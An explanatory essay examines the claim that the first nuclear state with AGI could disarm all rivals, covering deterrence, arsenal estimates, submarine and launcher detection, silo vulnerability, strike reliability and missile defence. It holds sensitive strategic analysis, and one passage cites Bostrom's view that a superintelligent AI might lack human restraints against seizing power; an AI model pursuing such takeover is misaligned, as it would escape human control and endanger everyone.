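# Would the first state with AGI become the only nuclear power, and what would that do to the international order?

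## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and since the early Cold War the fear of nuclear retaliation has helped keep the strongest of them from fighting an all-out war with each other. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Some writers argue that the first nuclear-armed state to build AGI could use it to disable every other state's nuclear weapons. That state would then have a nuclear monopoly and could threaten any other state without facing nuclear threats in return.

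*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib, states this scenario most plainly. If one nuclear power developed AGI before the others, they write, "it would quickly become the only nuclear armed nation." It might then demand tribute from other countries under threat of annihilation, or annex large parts of the world. Goldstein and Salib present this as the consequence of a view that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in 2024, not as their own prediction, and they say they are unsure whether that view is right. They point out that nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines, and that nobody can directly hack a bomb that is not on a network, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be hackable.

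In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner starts from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. They would develop sensors that could find the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones could cross a border unseen and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and that months might be enough during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI and its abilities rise rapidly.

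The historical evidence offered for this is the 1991 Gulf War. A coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's broke the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. This supports a claim about conventional war well, but the nuclear claim rather weakly. The coalition could lose 31 tanks and still triumph, but if a strike on a nuclear arsenal missed 31 warheads, the attacker could lose 31 cities.

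The two versions of the claim also differ in the AI they assume and the arsenals they cover. Aschenbrenner writes about superintelligence taking out "an adversary's nuclear deterrent". Goldstein and Salib write about AGI eliminating every rival arsenal, and they use the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. A state whose AI is as good as capable engineers has, in effect, an enormous engineering staff. But it still has to invent technology such as a new submarine detector, then test, build and deploy it. When Goldstein and Salib say "quickly", they therefore implicitly assume either that AGI leads to superintelligence within a short time or that a very large number of human-level systems is enough.

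The claim is about AI that a state directs at other states' weapons. AI inside a state's own nuclear command system raises different, more familiar dangers, which exist even if no state ever gains a lead in AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), for example, warns that such tools could shorten the time for human judgment and lead commanders to trust outputs that are confident but wrong.

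### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response whose harm to the attacker would outweigh anything the attack could gain. In 1946, the American strategist Bernard Brodie argued that in the nuclear age the chief purpose of armed forces had to change from winning wars to averting them.

If a surprise attack could destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons, its threat to retaliate would do little to deter an attack, and in a crisis both the country and its nuclear rival would have a reason to strike first. Nuclear powers therefore try to acquire second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a nuclear attack. Two countries that both have it are in a state of mutual assured destruction, in which each can destroy the other even if the other strikes first.

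The United States, Russia and China divide their nuclear weapons among submarines, land-based missiles and bombers, a combination known as the triad. They keep all three because each has a different weakness.

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. A nuclear-powered boat can stay under water for months and fire at targets thousands of kilometres away. Britain's nuclear force relies on submarines alone. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that the one British boat at sea at any time carries about 40 warheads.

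Land-based missiles are kept either in silos, which satellites can locate, or on heavy trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. Silo missiles can launch within minutes, so an attacker has to hit them before the other side's leaders decide to fire. Bombers are the easiest to destroy because they sit on airfields. Ukraine, which has neither nuclear weapons nor AGI, damaged several Russian strategic bombers with drones in 2025, which helped reduce the fleet from about 67 aircraft to about 60. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia spread many of its bombers across more bases that year.

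Strategists call an attack on nuclear forces, rather than cities, counterforce. Such an attack may aim only at damage limitation, which means reducing the harm that retaliation could do without eliminating it. A disarming, or "splendid," first strike leaves the victim unable to retaliate at all. A state that can disarm another without suffering serious retaliation has nuclear primacy over it.

A strike would have to be nearly perfect to leave only one nuclear power. If an attack destroyed 99 percent of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads, about 18 would remain, not counting warheads in storage.

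An attempt to disarm the large powers would fail today. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a counterforce strike would now end in mutual destruction, because the victim could probably still launch a large response. Its argument for how this could change is less exotic than Aschenbrenner's and is based on cost. It argues that by the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, and a leader could then afford counterforce systems that are now out of reach. *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* credits Russia and China with secure second-strike forces but calls North Korea's arsenal very small and highly vulnerable. A state could therefore be able to disarm one nuclear rival long before it could disarm them all.

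### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda give these estimates for January 2026. The stockpile is every warhead available for military use. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The last column counts nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines, some of which are always in maintenance.

| State | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Missile submarines |
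|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 13 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 14 |
| China | 620 | 34 | 6 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 4 |
| India | 190 | 12 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 0 | none |
| Israel | 90 | 0 | none |
| North Korea | 60 | 0 | none |
| Total | 9,745 | 4,012 | 44 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. These numbers are less certain than they look, because most nuclear states publish little about their arsenals, and the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments, New START, expired in February 2026.

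These arsenals are also changing. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), China is adding to its arsenal faster than any other country and may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030. A leading state that designed a disarming strike around the arsenals of 2026 would face different ones by the time the strike was ready.

### What being the only nuclear power would require

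If the United States is the leader, eight other countries hold 6,045 usable warheads between them. Russia, China and North Korea, which American planners treat as adversaries, have 5,080 of these, India and Pakistan have 360, and Britain, France and Israel have 605. If China is the leader, the total is 9,125, including the weapons of Russia and Pakistan, with which Beijing has close ties.

An American government could tolerate its allies' nuclear weapons. Its adversaries would then have none, but it would not be the only nuclear power, and the scenario in which every other state pays tribute would fail if even one ally refused. France could refuse because it has its own submarines, missiles and warheads. Britain's position is less clear, since it owns its warheads and submarines but draws its missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy. Both have begun to hedge against American policy. In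 July 2025 they declared that they could coordinate their independent nuclear forces against extreme threats to Europe, a step that Kristensen and Korda connect with doubts about American commitments. To become the only nuclear power, Washington would have to persuade Britain and France to give up their weapons or treat them as targets.

An attacker would also have to disarm weapons other than missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists other ways to deliver a warhead: a torpedo aimed at a coastal city, a stealth bomber, or a bomb that agents smuggled into the country years earlier. The smuggled bomb would be especially hard to find, because it would not be in any silo or submarine that the attacker was watching.

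A state might also rebuild its arsenal after a disarming strike. More than half of the world's usable warheads, 5,733, are in storage rather than with operational forces. Russia and the United States together have another 2,362 retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. Some states also have spare fissile material. North Korea may have enough for at least 90 warheads, about 30 more than it seems to have assembled. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Israel has enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads, against an estimated stockpile of 90. A strike that destroyed every missile but missed the bunkers would leave its victim with the hardest part of a new arsenal already done. The victim would still need a way to deliver the warheads, but a desperate government might settle for a truck or a cargo ship.

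The claim also depends on countries without nuclear weapons not building them. SIPRI notes a growing role for nuclear weapons in the defence debates of several such states in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. A state that had just disarmed eight others by force would give every other country a strong reason to want a bomb. To stay the only nuclear power, it would have to do more than win a war. It would have to inspect or control reactors, enrichment plants and stores of fissile material all over the world indefinitely, which is closer to governing.

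### Where the idea comes from

The argument comes from the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state with such an advantage would have a large enough lead to impose its will on all its rivals.

The result might be what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control basic matters such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The tribute and annexation in Goldstein and Salib's scenario are crude forms of this control over taxation and territory.

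Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* treats a state as having a decisive strategic advantage once it can incapacitate all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. This test is useful because it is concrete enough to ask an engineer or an admiral about, but it may be too easy to pass. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that domination may be a much higher bar than the power to destroy, and may require safety from future attacks as well as existing ones. A state could pass Pimpale's test at the time of a strike and fail the stricter one a few years later if another state rebuilt its arsenal.

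A state with such an advantage might also choose not to use it. Bostrom's own historical example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945–1949, which did not lead to American world government. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks much of what restrains humans in that position would not restrain an artificial system. Humans are reluctant, for example, to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. In the claim considered here, a human government would make the decision, so these restraints count against the leading state using its advantage.

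In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states will sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They distinguish two outcomes that "winning the AI race" could mean, a strategic monopoly and subnuclear dominance. With a strategic monopoly, one state's AI overturns nuclear deterrence itself and leaves the others unable to resist it. With subnuclear dominance, the leader is overwhelmingly superior in cyber operations, drones and conventional war, but its rivals still have working nuclear arsenals.

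Goldstein and Salib also argue that if deterrence holds, an America that lost the AI race would probably no longer be able to police the globe but could still defend its own territory. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani similarly stress in an interview with 80,000 Hours that deterrence firmly limits what any state can impose on a nuclear-armed adversary, and that without it a state could gain unrivalled power to coerce. The claim that the first state with AGI becomes the only nuclear power is about strategic monopoly, so evidence that AI wins conventional wars does not establish it.

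### The five premises

For the claim to be true, all of the following have to hold.

1. One nuclear-armed state gets far ahead of the others in AI.
2. It turns that lead into the ability to disarm them.
3. It finishes before they adapt their forces or attack.
4. Its leaders are willing to use this ability, or to threaten to.
5. It can enforce its demands, and keep enforcing them.

Aschenbrenner, the claim's main proponent, says that a lead of a couple of years would be decisive. In the same chapter, he warns that China could match the United States by stealing its algorithms, or take the finished system outright, because security at American laboratories was so poor. The lead also has to be long compared with the time disarmament takes, which nobody knows. Two years is plenty of time to write software but very little to build hardware such as a fleet of underwater sensors.

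To turn its lead into the ability to disarm its rivals, the state would need both scientific advances and manufacturing. Even with better research, it could not rehearse the attack against the real target. It could test a sensor on its own submarines and a cyber weapon on a copy of a rival's network, but it would learn whether the whole plan works only by carrying it out. It would have to trust its AI's assessment that nothing had been missed, and it would risk losing its own cities to retaliation if that assessment was wrong.

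Rivals will respond in the meantime. Goldstein and Salib mention that a frightened government could let more people authorize a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. Such measures would make accidental war more likely, but they would also make a disarming strike harder, and they may take less time to set up than the capability they are meant to defeat.

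Willingness and enforcement depend on people, and better AI does not settle them. A government able to disarm its rivals might decline to run the risk, or its officers and public might not go along. If it did go ahead, it would be attempting compellence, which means using threats to make a target do something or give something up. A threat to destroy a city is poorly suited to demands such as collecting taxes from it.

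The claim needs all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the claim would have about a 33 percent chance. But the premises are not independent. A sudden jump to superintelligence would make the first three more likely together, so multiplying the separate chances would understate the leader's prospects. The leader's willingness to use a disarming capability has the opposite effect, because the more convinced rivals are that the leader would use it, the stronger their reason to attack while they still can.

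## Could AI find and destroy a rival's hidden nuclear weapons?

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines and missile trucks, which are fragile but hidden, as well as missiles in hardened silos. Silos are easy to locate, but a warhead has to explode almost on top of one to destroy the missile inside. AI would help mainly with finding weapons, so it threatens submarines and trucks more than silos. More accurate missiles had put silos at risk well before anyone connected AGI with nuclear strategy.

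Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation thinks a state with a large lead in AI could expose all these forces by the mid-2030s. This would take no new physics, because most of the necessary sensors exist or are in development, and AI would make them cheap enough to deploy in huge numbers. Sceptics doubt that more sensors would be enough against an opponent who is trying to hide.

### Submarines

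American missile submarines patrol alone and can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic radiation, so navies search mostly by sound. Modern submarines are much quieter than the sea around them. Stefanick (2025) notes in *Undersea nuclear forces* that nuclear-powered submarines have so much trouble detecting each other that they occasionally collide.

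Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to hear, and their ports are close to American allies who can watch the submarines leave. Russia and China therefore keep them in guarded home waters, which naval strategists call bastions. Russia's are probably in the Barents and Kara Seas and the Sea of Okhotsk, and China's in the South China Sea and the Yellow Sea. An American submarine hunting there has less water to search but faces mines, aircraft and enemy attack submarines.

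AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals, as Sam Winter-Levy describes in the 80,000 Hours interview. Sonar might pick up a faint sound, a magnetic detector might register the disturbance from a steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect the slight wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Any one of these readings could easily be a false alarm, but a system that compared readings from thousands of sensors might find several that fit the same submarine.

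Pimpale also proposes satellites that measure depth with laser pulses. These might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. But a satellite gives only a brief sighting. Six hours later, a submarine travelling at 20 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 45,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Denmark. Pimpale therefore thinks only underwater drones could track submarines continuously.

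The drones are the weakest part of this plan. Most current drones have little endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing their position, and Winter-Levy expects that an attacker would need an enormous number to watch even part of the ocean. Crewed submarines could not do the job instead. By Stefanick's count, the US Navy had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need them for other work. AGI could help a lot by designing drones with better batteries or finding cheaper ways to build them. But the attacker would still have to get the drones into place, and a drone that followed a Russian submarine around the Barents Sea would itself be a target.

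Stefanick expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, and judges that they will probably remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. One reason is that defenders can disrupt every stage of a search. They can jam sensors or feed them false signals, for example by playing a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. The other reason is that sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than on the far side of an ocean, so a country can use them to guard its own submarines before a distant enemy can use them to hunt.

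Stefanick also assumes that the two sides' technology will improve in parallel, but people who expect a decisive AI lead reject that assumption. If the leader's sensors were ten years ahead, the advantage of home waters would matter less, though background noise and decoys would still hinder detection.

A government that doubted its submarines could stay hidden at sea could move them to lakes, where enemy navies could not follow. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon relays the suggestion that the United States could use Lake Superior, Russia Lake Baikal and China Lake Qinghai. Lake Qinghai is only about 30 metres deep, so this would work better for Russia than for China.

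The Cold War provides good evidence that submarines can temporarily lose their ability to hide. From the 1950s the United States laid networks of underwater microphones, and computers on shore picked out the sound of Soviet submarines from the noise of the ocean. Aircraft and attack submarines then pursued them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) reports that in some periods the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, from port to sea and back. Moscow learned of the problem in the late 1960s and took more than a decade to develop good countermeasures. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) concludes that American efforts to track submarines and mobile missiles, during and after the Cold War, achieved more than most analysts recognize.

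These openings never came close to disarming the Soviet Union, which also had silos and bombers. They also depended on Soviet submarines being noisy and having to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, points out that Cold War data can show how vulnerable submarines were then, but not now. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, object that Lieber and Press give no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines are vulnerable.

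The leader in AI is more likely to be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear-armed submarines if that leader is the United States rather than China. Erickson (2026) judges in *Statement for the Record* that the United States still has a substantial qualitative lead in undersea warfare, although China is making steady progress. The United States would be looking for noisier submarines in smaller seas, while China would have to find the quietest submarines in the world in two oceans.

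Concealment can also fail suddenly, as the Cold War showed. Lieber and Press note that if an enemy discovers a way to find hidden forces, those forces can go from safe to completely vulnerable almost overnight, and their owner may not know. A navy that does not know an enemy is following its submarines has no reason to start work on countermeasures.

### Road-mobile launchers

In peacetime, most missile trucks sit in garrisons or hardened shelters. In a crisis, they drive out and move between hiding places such as tunnels, bridges and forests. An attacker has to find all of them deep inside enemy territory and destroy them at about the same time as its other targets.

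In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, as Lieber and Press recall in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*. Aschenbrenner uses the same war to show what a technological lead can do, but it is weaker evidence that such a lead would let a state find hidden weapons.

Sensors have improved a great deal since then. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellites. The French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993 weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million each to build and had a resolution of 10 metres. A SkySat, which the company Planet operates today, weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and has a resolution of half a metre. Planet's 21 SkySats photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to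 raise this to as many as 30. Even 30 evenly spaced visits would leave gaps of 48 minutes, and SkySats cannot see through cloud. Radar satellites can, and newer ways of processing their data can also pick out moving vehicles.

Lieber and Press modelled a hunt for North Korea's launchers. If the United States and its allies pooled their radar satellites, one would pass as often as every 24 minutes. Four drones flying 80 kilometres outside the country could watch 54 percent of its roads. Four stealthy drones inside it, each allowed five minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle, could inspect 84 percent. Together the two groups covered 97 percent.

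Those figures measure how much road the drones could see, not how many launchers they would find. A drone could mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, or air defences could shoot it down. The results also do not apply directly to much larger countries, which Ludvik notes Lieber and Press concede in a footnote. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times.

AI would help most with analyzing large amounts of data. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably already collects more than its analysts can examine, and that China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training an image-recognition system. Faster analysis would also reduce the area an attacker has to hit. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area that a launcher could have reached since it was last seen. On open ground, this area grows with the square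 of the time elapsed, so cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 10 would reduce it to one-ninth.

The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast could be anywhere in an area four times as large. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani describes other countermeasures from a study by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. A state could hang netting over its roads or build decoys that look and move like launchers. In a crisis, it could attack the satellites and move its launchers while the attacker could not see them. Netting and decoys do not require good AI, so a state far behind in the AI race could still use them.

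Lieber and Press doubt that such measures would restore the old level of safety. States that hunt nuclear forces are usually richer than the states that hide them, and a hider has to defeat every kind of sensor at once. Many countermeasures also create new weaknesses. A launcher crew that stays off the radio is harder to locate but easier to cut off from its commanders. If North Korea kept its launchers away from the coast, where drones can watch from outside the country, it would have a smaller area to hide them in. Extra guards around a site can reveal its location. These points are persuasive for North Korea, which is small, poor and facing the United States, but weaker for Russia and China, which have far more room and can shoot at satellites.

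### Silos

Concrete and steel protect missiles in silos, as does the ability to launch them quickly. Accurate missiles have made the concrete much less effective. Lieber and Press calculate that in 1985 the best American land-based missile warhead had about a 54 percent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. By 2017 an improved guidance system had raised this to 74 percent. For the most capable submarine-launched warhead, the chance rose from 9 percent to 80 percent. Their Belfer Center brief puts the last figure at about 90 percent, probably because it assumes more reliable missiles.

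Greater accuracy also makes it easier to fire several warheads at one silo, because a warhead that explodes off target throws up a cloud of debris that can destroy the next one to arrive. Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 an attack with two warheads per target would have left 42 of 200 silos and 8 of 100 hardened shelters for mobile missiles standing. They estimate that the same kind of attack with 2017 missiles would leave none, if spare missiles replaced those that failed soon after launch.

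A defender could respond by building stronger silos. Leitenberg (2026) notes that hardening a silo to 2,000 pounds per square inch can probably cancel an attacker's ability to destroy it if the accuracy and yield of the attacker's missiles stay the same. But the silos in Lieber and Press's calculations are already stronger than that, so further hardening would add less protection than it once did.

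Greater accuracy could also reduce civilian deaths from an attack. A large warhead must explode near the ground to destroy a silo, and the explosion draws up soil that comes down as radioactive fallout. A very small warhead can explode high enough to avoid most of this, but only if it is extremely accurate. Lieber and Press simulated attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. Ten warheads of 455 kilotons each caused millions of deaths across the Korean peninsula. Twenty bombs of 0.3 kilotons each also destroyed every site with a probability above 95 percent. Deaths from the smaller bombs were comparable to those in a conventional operation, as long as the sites were outside cities.

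Pimpale extends this result to a full disarming strike, arguing that it would kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions and that leaders might then be more willing to order one. This extension is doubtful because the small weapons in the simulation are bombs dropped by aircraft, and a bomber takes hours to reach a silo whose missile can launch in minutes. An attacker would need equally accurate small warheads on fast missiles. Pimpale does expect missiles to become accurate to within a few metres, and notes that a missile fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes.

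Launching quickly is therefore the main protection left for missiles in silos. Lieber and Press say their estimates leave out the possibility that the victim detects the attack and launches before the attacker's warheads arrive. If it does, the warheads will destroy empty silos.

### Deception and the missing test

Even if each kind of weapon became easier to find, the attacker would have to combine all the separate operations into one attack. Fearon argues that a disarming strike would fail at this stage because it would require thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and the people who operate them. Without a full rehearsal, the attacker would have to rely on simulations based on its own assumptions about equipment and procedures that the enemy keeps secret. Fearon does not see how AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

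The attacker could test one part of the plan by following enemy submarines without attacking them, as the United States did for years during the Cold War. If AI-directed drones followed every Russian submarine for five years without losing track of any, an American president would have good reason to trust them. But that record would cover only peacetime, and Russia might be saving decoys, jammers and routes for a war.

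According to Fearon, Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining the sensor data for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer. Geist bases this on results in theoretical computer science. The defender can make the problem arbitrarily harder by adding decoys and other deceptions, probably with the help of its own AI.

Results showing that a problem is intractable often concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so a method that usually works may still be feasible, though it would not be reliable enough for a disarming strike.

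The argument from missing information is stronger, because it does not depend on how hard the computation is. If metal netting reflects a radar pulse, the returning signal contains nothing about the truck underneath, so a more intelligent computer could not extract that information from it. Fearon gives a similar example of a general who chooses among several plans by flipping a coin in private. AGI cannot know the choice before the order goes out. A launcher crew could pick its next hiding place the same way. An attacker could still find the truck after it moved, but could not predict where it would go.

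### How reliable would the attack have to be?

Suppose a rival has 8 submarines at sea and 100 launchers on the road, and the attacker has to destroy all 108. If each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all of them succeed is *p*¹⁰⁸.

| Reliability of each attack | Chance of destroying all 108 | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 34% | 1.1 |
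| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

If an attacker could find and destroy each weapon with 95 percent reliability, some would still almost certainly survive. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could matter more than missing several targets on land.

Attacking every target twice helps most when the two attacks fail independently. If each attack is 95 percent reliable, two independent attacks destroy a target 99.75 percent of the time, which raises the chance of destroying every target from 0.4 percent to 76 percent. A second missile is a good safeguard against engine failure, because one missile's faulty engine has no effect on the next, but it does not help if the launcher has moved, because both warheads will hit the place it left.

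A wrong location is one example of a shared fault, a single cause that makes many attacks fail together. Shared faults can favour the attacker. Suppose each attack is still 95 percent reliable, but every failure has the same cause, such as an error in the software that identifies targets. The attacker then has a 95 percent chance of destroying every weapon and a 5 percent chance of destroying none. Complete success is far more likely than with independent attacks, but failure means facing the rival's whole arsenal instead of five or six weapons.

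A shared fault would add to the risk from ordinary failures. If the weapons are each 99.9 percent reliable, a separate 5 percent chance that the whole system fails lowers the chance of complete success from 90 percent to 85 percent. Improving the individual weapons could not raise it above 95 percent. A strike that relied on one AI system would be especially exposed to this risk, since a decoy that fooled the system once could fool it everywhere.

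Weapons the attacker doesn't know about are an even bigger problem. If the rival has a 109th weapon that the attacker has never noticed, the chance of complete success is zero, however well the other 108 attacks go. If there is a 10 percent chance that the list is incomplete, even 99.9 percent reliability against each known weapon gives only about an 81 percent chance of success. An attacker can measure how often its missiles work, but it can only guess at the 10 percent because it has no good way to count the weapons it has failed to find.

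### Is it worth destroying 90 or 98 percent?

The analysis so far has counted an attack as a failure if even one weapon survives, but nuclear strategists have long disagreed about whether that is the right standard. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of China's estimated 620 warheads would leave 62, and one that destroyed 98 percent would leave about 12. Destroying the same shares of North Korea's 60 would leave 6 and about 1.

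Theorists of mutual destruction think these differences hardly matter before a war, because twelve warheads could destroy twelve cities and no political goal is worth that. NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an "optimistic" school which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal can have a large deterrent effect, since an attacker with a 90 percent chance of complete success would still be deterred by the 10 percent chance of falling short. Fearon adds that contests between nuclear powers work like auctions, in which the side that cares more can accept a higher risk of nuclear war. A state can still compete in this way with only a few surviving weapons.

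Advocates of damage limitation start from the possibility that deterrence has already failed. If a conventional war is about to turn nuclear, striking the enemy's arsenal might cut the number of warheads a country faces from 620 to 62, or from 62 to 12, and each one stopped could save a city. Lieber and Press argue that the ability to do this could also discourage weaker countries from starting conventional wars, or from escalating when they are losing. They acknowledge that it could also tempt its owner to attack, and give potential victims a reason to build more weapons or strike first.

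The two schools disagree partly about facts, such as how likely a war is to turn nuclear whatever the United States does. People who think this is quite likely will spend a lot to make such a war less destructive, while people who think that preparing to fight it makes it more likely will see the same spending as a danger. Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, argues that American planning for attacks on nuclear forces contributes to the risks of escalation, a new arms race and proliferation. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024) replies that Russia and China were expanding their arsenals well before the United States began its current modernization. It also argues that a minimal force aimed at cities would be more likely to undermine deterrence, and would require a hugely expensive expansion of conventional forces. The timing is evidence against the idea that the current American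 modernization caused the build-up, but it is weak evidence on whether earlier American weapons designed to attack nuclear forces did.

Damage limitation makes most sense against a small arsenal, because destroying 98 percent of it would leave few or no weapons. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) accept that planning for damage limitation against such an arsenal might be worth the dangers under a narrow set of conditions. They also warn that the United States must not rely on nuclear counterforce to support a more assertive foreign policy, because this would unjustifiably raise the probability of nuclear war. The same warning would apply to a government that used its ability to destroy 98 percent of a rival's weapons to demand tribute.

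## Could AI block retaliation by missile defence or by disabling command systems?

An attacker that destroyed 98 percent of a rival's weapons could still gain a nuclear monopoly if it could prevent retaliation with the other 2 percent. It could shoot down the surviving missiles in flight or cut their crews off from the leaders who would order them to fire. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike is viable only with missile defence, because even a well-executed attack would probably miss a submarine, a few missile trucks, or some missiles that left their silos in time.

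### How missile defence works

A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes to fly between Russia or China and the United States. In that time a defence has to detect the launch, track whatever the missile releases, tell the warheads from the decoys, and hit the warheads. Infrared satellites pick up the hot exhaust. Radars then track the objects, which move through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, and computers predict their paths so that interceptors can meet them. The interceptors that now protect the United States destroy warheads by colliding with them and carry no explosive.

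The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains why it is hard to choose when to intercept a missile. During the boost phase, which lasts three to five minutes, the missile is bright and still carries all its warheads, but an interceptor must already be close by. The midcourse phase lasts much longer, 20 to 30 minutes for a missile from North Korea. But with no air in space to slow anything down, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a missile can release many balloons. Air resistance separates the balloons from the warheads when they re-enter the atmosphere, but this terminal phase lasts less than a minute, so an interceptor can protect only the area near its base.

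The United States has 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, that can try to destroy an intercontinental missile in midcourse. Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. Suppose a first strike destroyed 99 percent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads and Russia fired the remaining 18 without any decoys. If the United States spread all 44 interceptors evenly among them, nearly three warheads would get through on average.

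Real performance could be much worse. Lamb and Grego (2025) say in *Golden Dome* that the system has not proved reliable even in carefully scripted tests, and that no one has solved the problem of telling warheads from decoys. Frederick Lamb is a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Laura Grego is research director of the global security programme at the Union of Concerned Scientists.

Defences against shorter-range missiles have a better record. In April and October 2024, Israel, the United States and their allies stopped 70 to 80 percent of the medium-range ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel. The defenders had advance warning, though, and the missiles were crude and carried conventional explosives. Stopping 80 percent prevents most of the damage from a conventional attack, but in an attack with 18 nuclear warheads it would let three or four through, each of which could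 destroy a city.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy suggests that AI could help with several of these steps by predicting trajectories faster, comparing data from many sensors to pick out decoys, and helping to design lighter, more agile interceptors. But a system that learns to recognize decoys needs reliable data on what they look like, and rivals have good reason to hide this. They could also feed it misleading data through missile tests that they expect the United States to watch. And if they put the real warhead inside a balloon identical to the empty ones, a sensor that measures only the outside may detect no difference.

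### How many interceptors would it take?

Suppose a rival launches 300 warheads and each interceptor has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target. This is a generous assumption, since it matches the best rate the defenders achieved against Iran's much slower missiles. If the defence fires three interceptors at each warhead, the chance that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, so about 2.4 warheads get through on average.

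| Shots at each object | Interceptors needed, no decoys | Warheads that get through, on average | Chance of stopping all 300 | Interceptors needed, ten decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 900 | 2.4 | 9% | 9,900 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.5 | 62% | 13,200 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.1 | 91% | 16,500 |

The last column assumes that the defence cannot tell decoys from warheads and has to fire at all 3,300 objects. A defence with enough time could fire once, check the result and fire again only at the objects it had missed. With a limit of four shots per object, it would use about 375 interceptors on average without decoys and about 4,100 with them. Both figures are much lower than they would be without checking between shots, but the decoys still multiply the number of interceptors used by eleven.

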